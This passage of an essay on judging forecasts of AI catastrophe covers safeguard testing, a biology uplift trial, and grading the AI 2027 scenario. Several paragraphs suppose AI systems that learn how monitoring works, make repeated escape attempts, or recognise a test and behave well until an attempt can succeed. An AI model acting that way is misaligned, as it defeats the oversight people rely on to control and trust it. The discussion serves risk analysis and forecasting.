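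Multiplying the probabilities of the links also gives the wrong answer if a forecaster forgets that the links can share a cause. Suppose safeguards fail in 10% of drills with an ordinary model, but in 50% of drills with a model that has learned how the monitoring works. A model that tries to escape is more likely to be the second kind, so the true risk could be up to five times the estimate based on the 10% figure.

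### Testing models with and without safeguards

An AI developer can score both conditional forecasts by running the same model with and without its safeguards, whereas a hydrologist can't observe the same river in the same spring with and without a higher levee. In a hypothetical test, researchers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests. The model gives useful help with 700 of them without safeguards and 35 with safeguards, so forecasts of 70% and 3.5% would both have been correct.

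These small tests are weak evidence about people who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 51% chance of getting help at least once. Safeguards that stop 95% of the requests that would otherwise succeed may stop only about half of determined attackers.

Safeguards may also do less in practice than in a developer's own tests. Scale AI compared two groups of non-experts doing biology tasks on a computer, one with language models and one with only the internet. The group with language models did better on nearly all the tasks. Almost 90% of that group said they had met no meaningful barriers to getting information that could also help someone do harm, even though the models had safeguards.

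AI help on a computer does not necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices tried to complete three laboratory tasks also used in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

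About five people (6.6%) in the internet group completed all three tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the AI group. The median forecast had been 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 20 people in that group should have succeeded, so the forecast was clearly too high. But with so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. The evidence is also old, and AI has improved greatly since.

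The trial compared groups with and without AI, so it did not measure how much the safeguards mattered. To measure that, Active Site would need a third group using the same models with their safeguards switched on.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who took a second survey lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would forecast if a repeat of the trial found that AI helped much more. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

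These answers roughly fit a formula in which the risk is 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success in the laboratory. It gives 0.3% at a success rate of 5%, 0.7% at 25% and 1.2% at 50%. On this reading, the forecasters attributed about two-thirds of the risk at the 5% level to causes that don't depend on novices' laboratory skills, possibly including accidents at professional laboratories, which also counted as human-caused. Even a perfect trial of novices would not test that part of the forecast.

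### Grading AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, provided the milestones are clear and matter outside a test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, contains many such predictions. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which people slow AI development and keep control. Nobody can grade the endings yet, but the scenario also described 2025 and 2026 in detail.

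The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on one coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

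The group concluded in February 2026 that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depended on how it combined its 15 predictions. A plain average gave 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each subject first. It had a reasonable case for this method, but it would have been better to choose it in 2025 because the group was grading its own work.

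The written predictions were harder to grade. The group thought most were on schedule, though the race between leading American companies was closer than the scenario had described. One reader complained that the scenario didn't define "frequently" when it predicted how often developers would update their models. He had expected daily or weekly updates, while the group counted a series of new versions as fulfilling the prediction.

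In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded a clear miss. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work into a single national effort in mid-2026, and there was no sign that this had happened.

Three months later, the group's forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress about 1.7 times, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Anyone who had used the grade of 65% to predict the rest of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

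Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article, they urge companies to pause or slow development. If companies do so, the forecast will be self-defeating, and a judge should leave it unscored. The judge will need to know beforehand what counts as substantial, or the forecasters could blame a missed date on a two-week pause.

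### Whether a good record on early links carries over

Forecasters who do well on one link often do badly on the next. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

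Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's results best, with median forecasts of 8% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group, compared with the virologists' 30% and 40%. People who expected little from AI did badly at predicting its test scores but well at predicting how novices would perform in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving superforecasters more weight than AI experts if anyone uses such estimates. The trial supports that advice, but the record of forecasts about AI progress counts against it, so a judge should weigh forecasters separately for each link.

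A sceptic can object that a forecaster's accuracy about AI capabilities has no bearing on their forecasts of catastrophe. People who warned about election deepfakes correctly predicted that almost anyone could make one, but they were wrong about the disruption. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that past data are mostly an unreliable guide to the conditions that matter. A count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would cover only today's technology and not the systems people are worried about.

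The objection is strongest when the early links hold, as they did in the optimist and pessimist example. Capability may be necessary for a catastrophe, but it does not show that one will follow. An early link that fails is more informative, because a catastrophe by this route requires every link to hold. If no AI system can run a month-long hacking operation by 2030, a catastrophe can't have happened this way by then, and both forecasters should lower their estimates for 2035.

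Evidence about safeguards could also greatly lower the pessimist's forecast. Suppose AI systems make 300 serious attempts to escape control and people stop every one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of stopping all 300 would be only 5%. The pessimist's 50% estimate that safeguards would fail would then look far too high. If he lowered it to 1% and changed nothing else, his forecast after the first three links would fall from 20% to 0.4%.

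The pessimist could reasonably refuse to lower his forecast if all 300 attempts came from systems much weaker than the one he fears. A more capable system might recognise a test, behave well until it expected to succeed, and then make an attempt unlike any earlier one. A long record of contained incidents would be like the ozone research before 1985, which was sound but missed the Antarctic hole. But if he can dismiss every test on a weaker system, no evidence could lower his forecast before the catastrophe. He should therefore say in advance how capable the systems would have to be, and how many attempts people would have to stop, before he lowered it.
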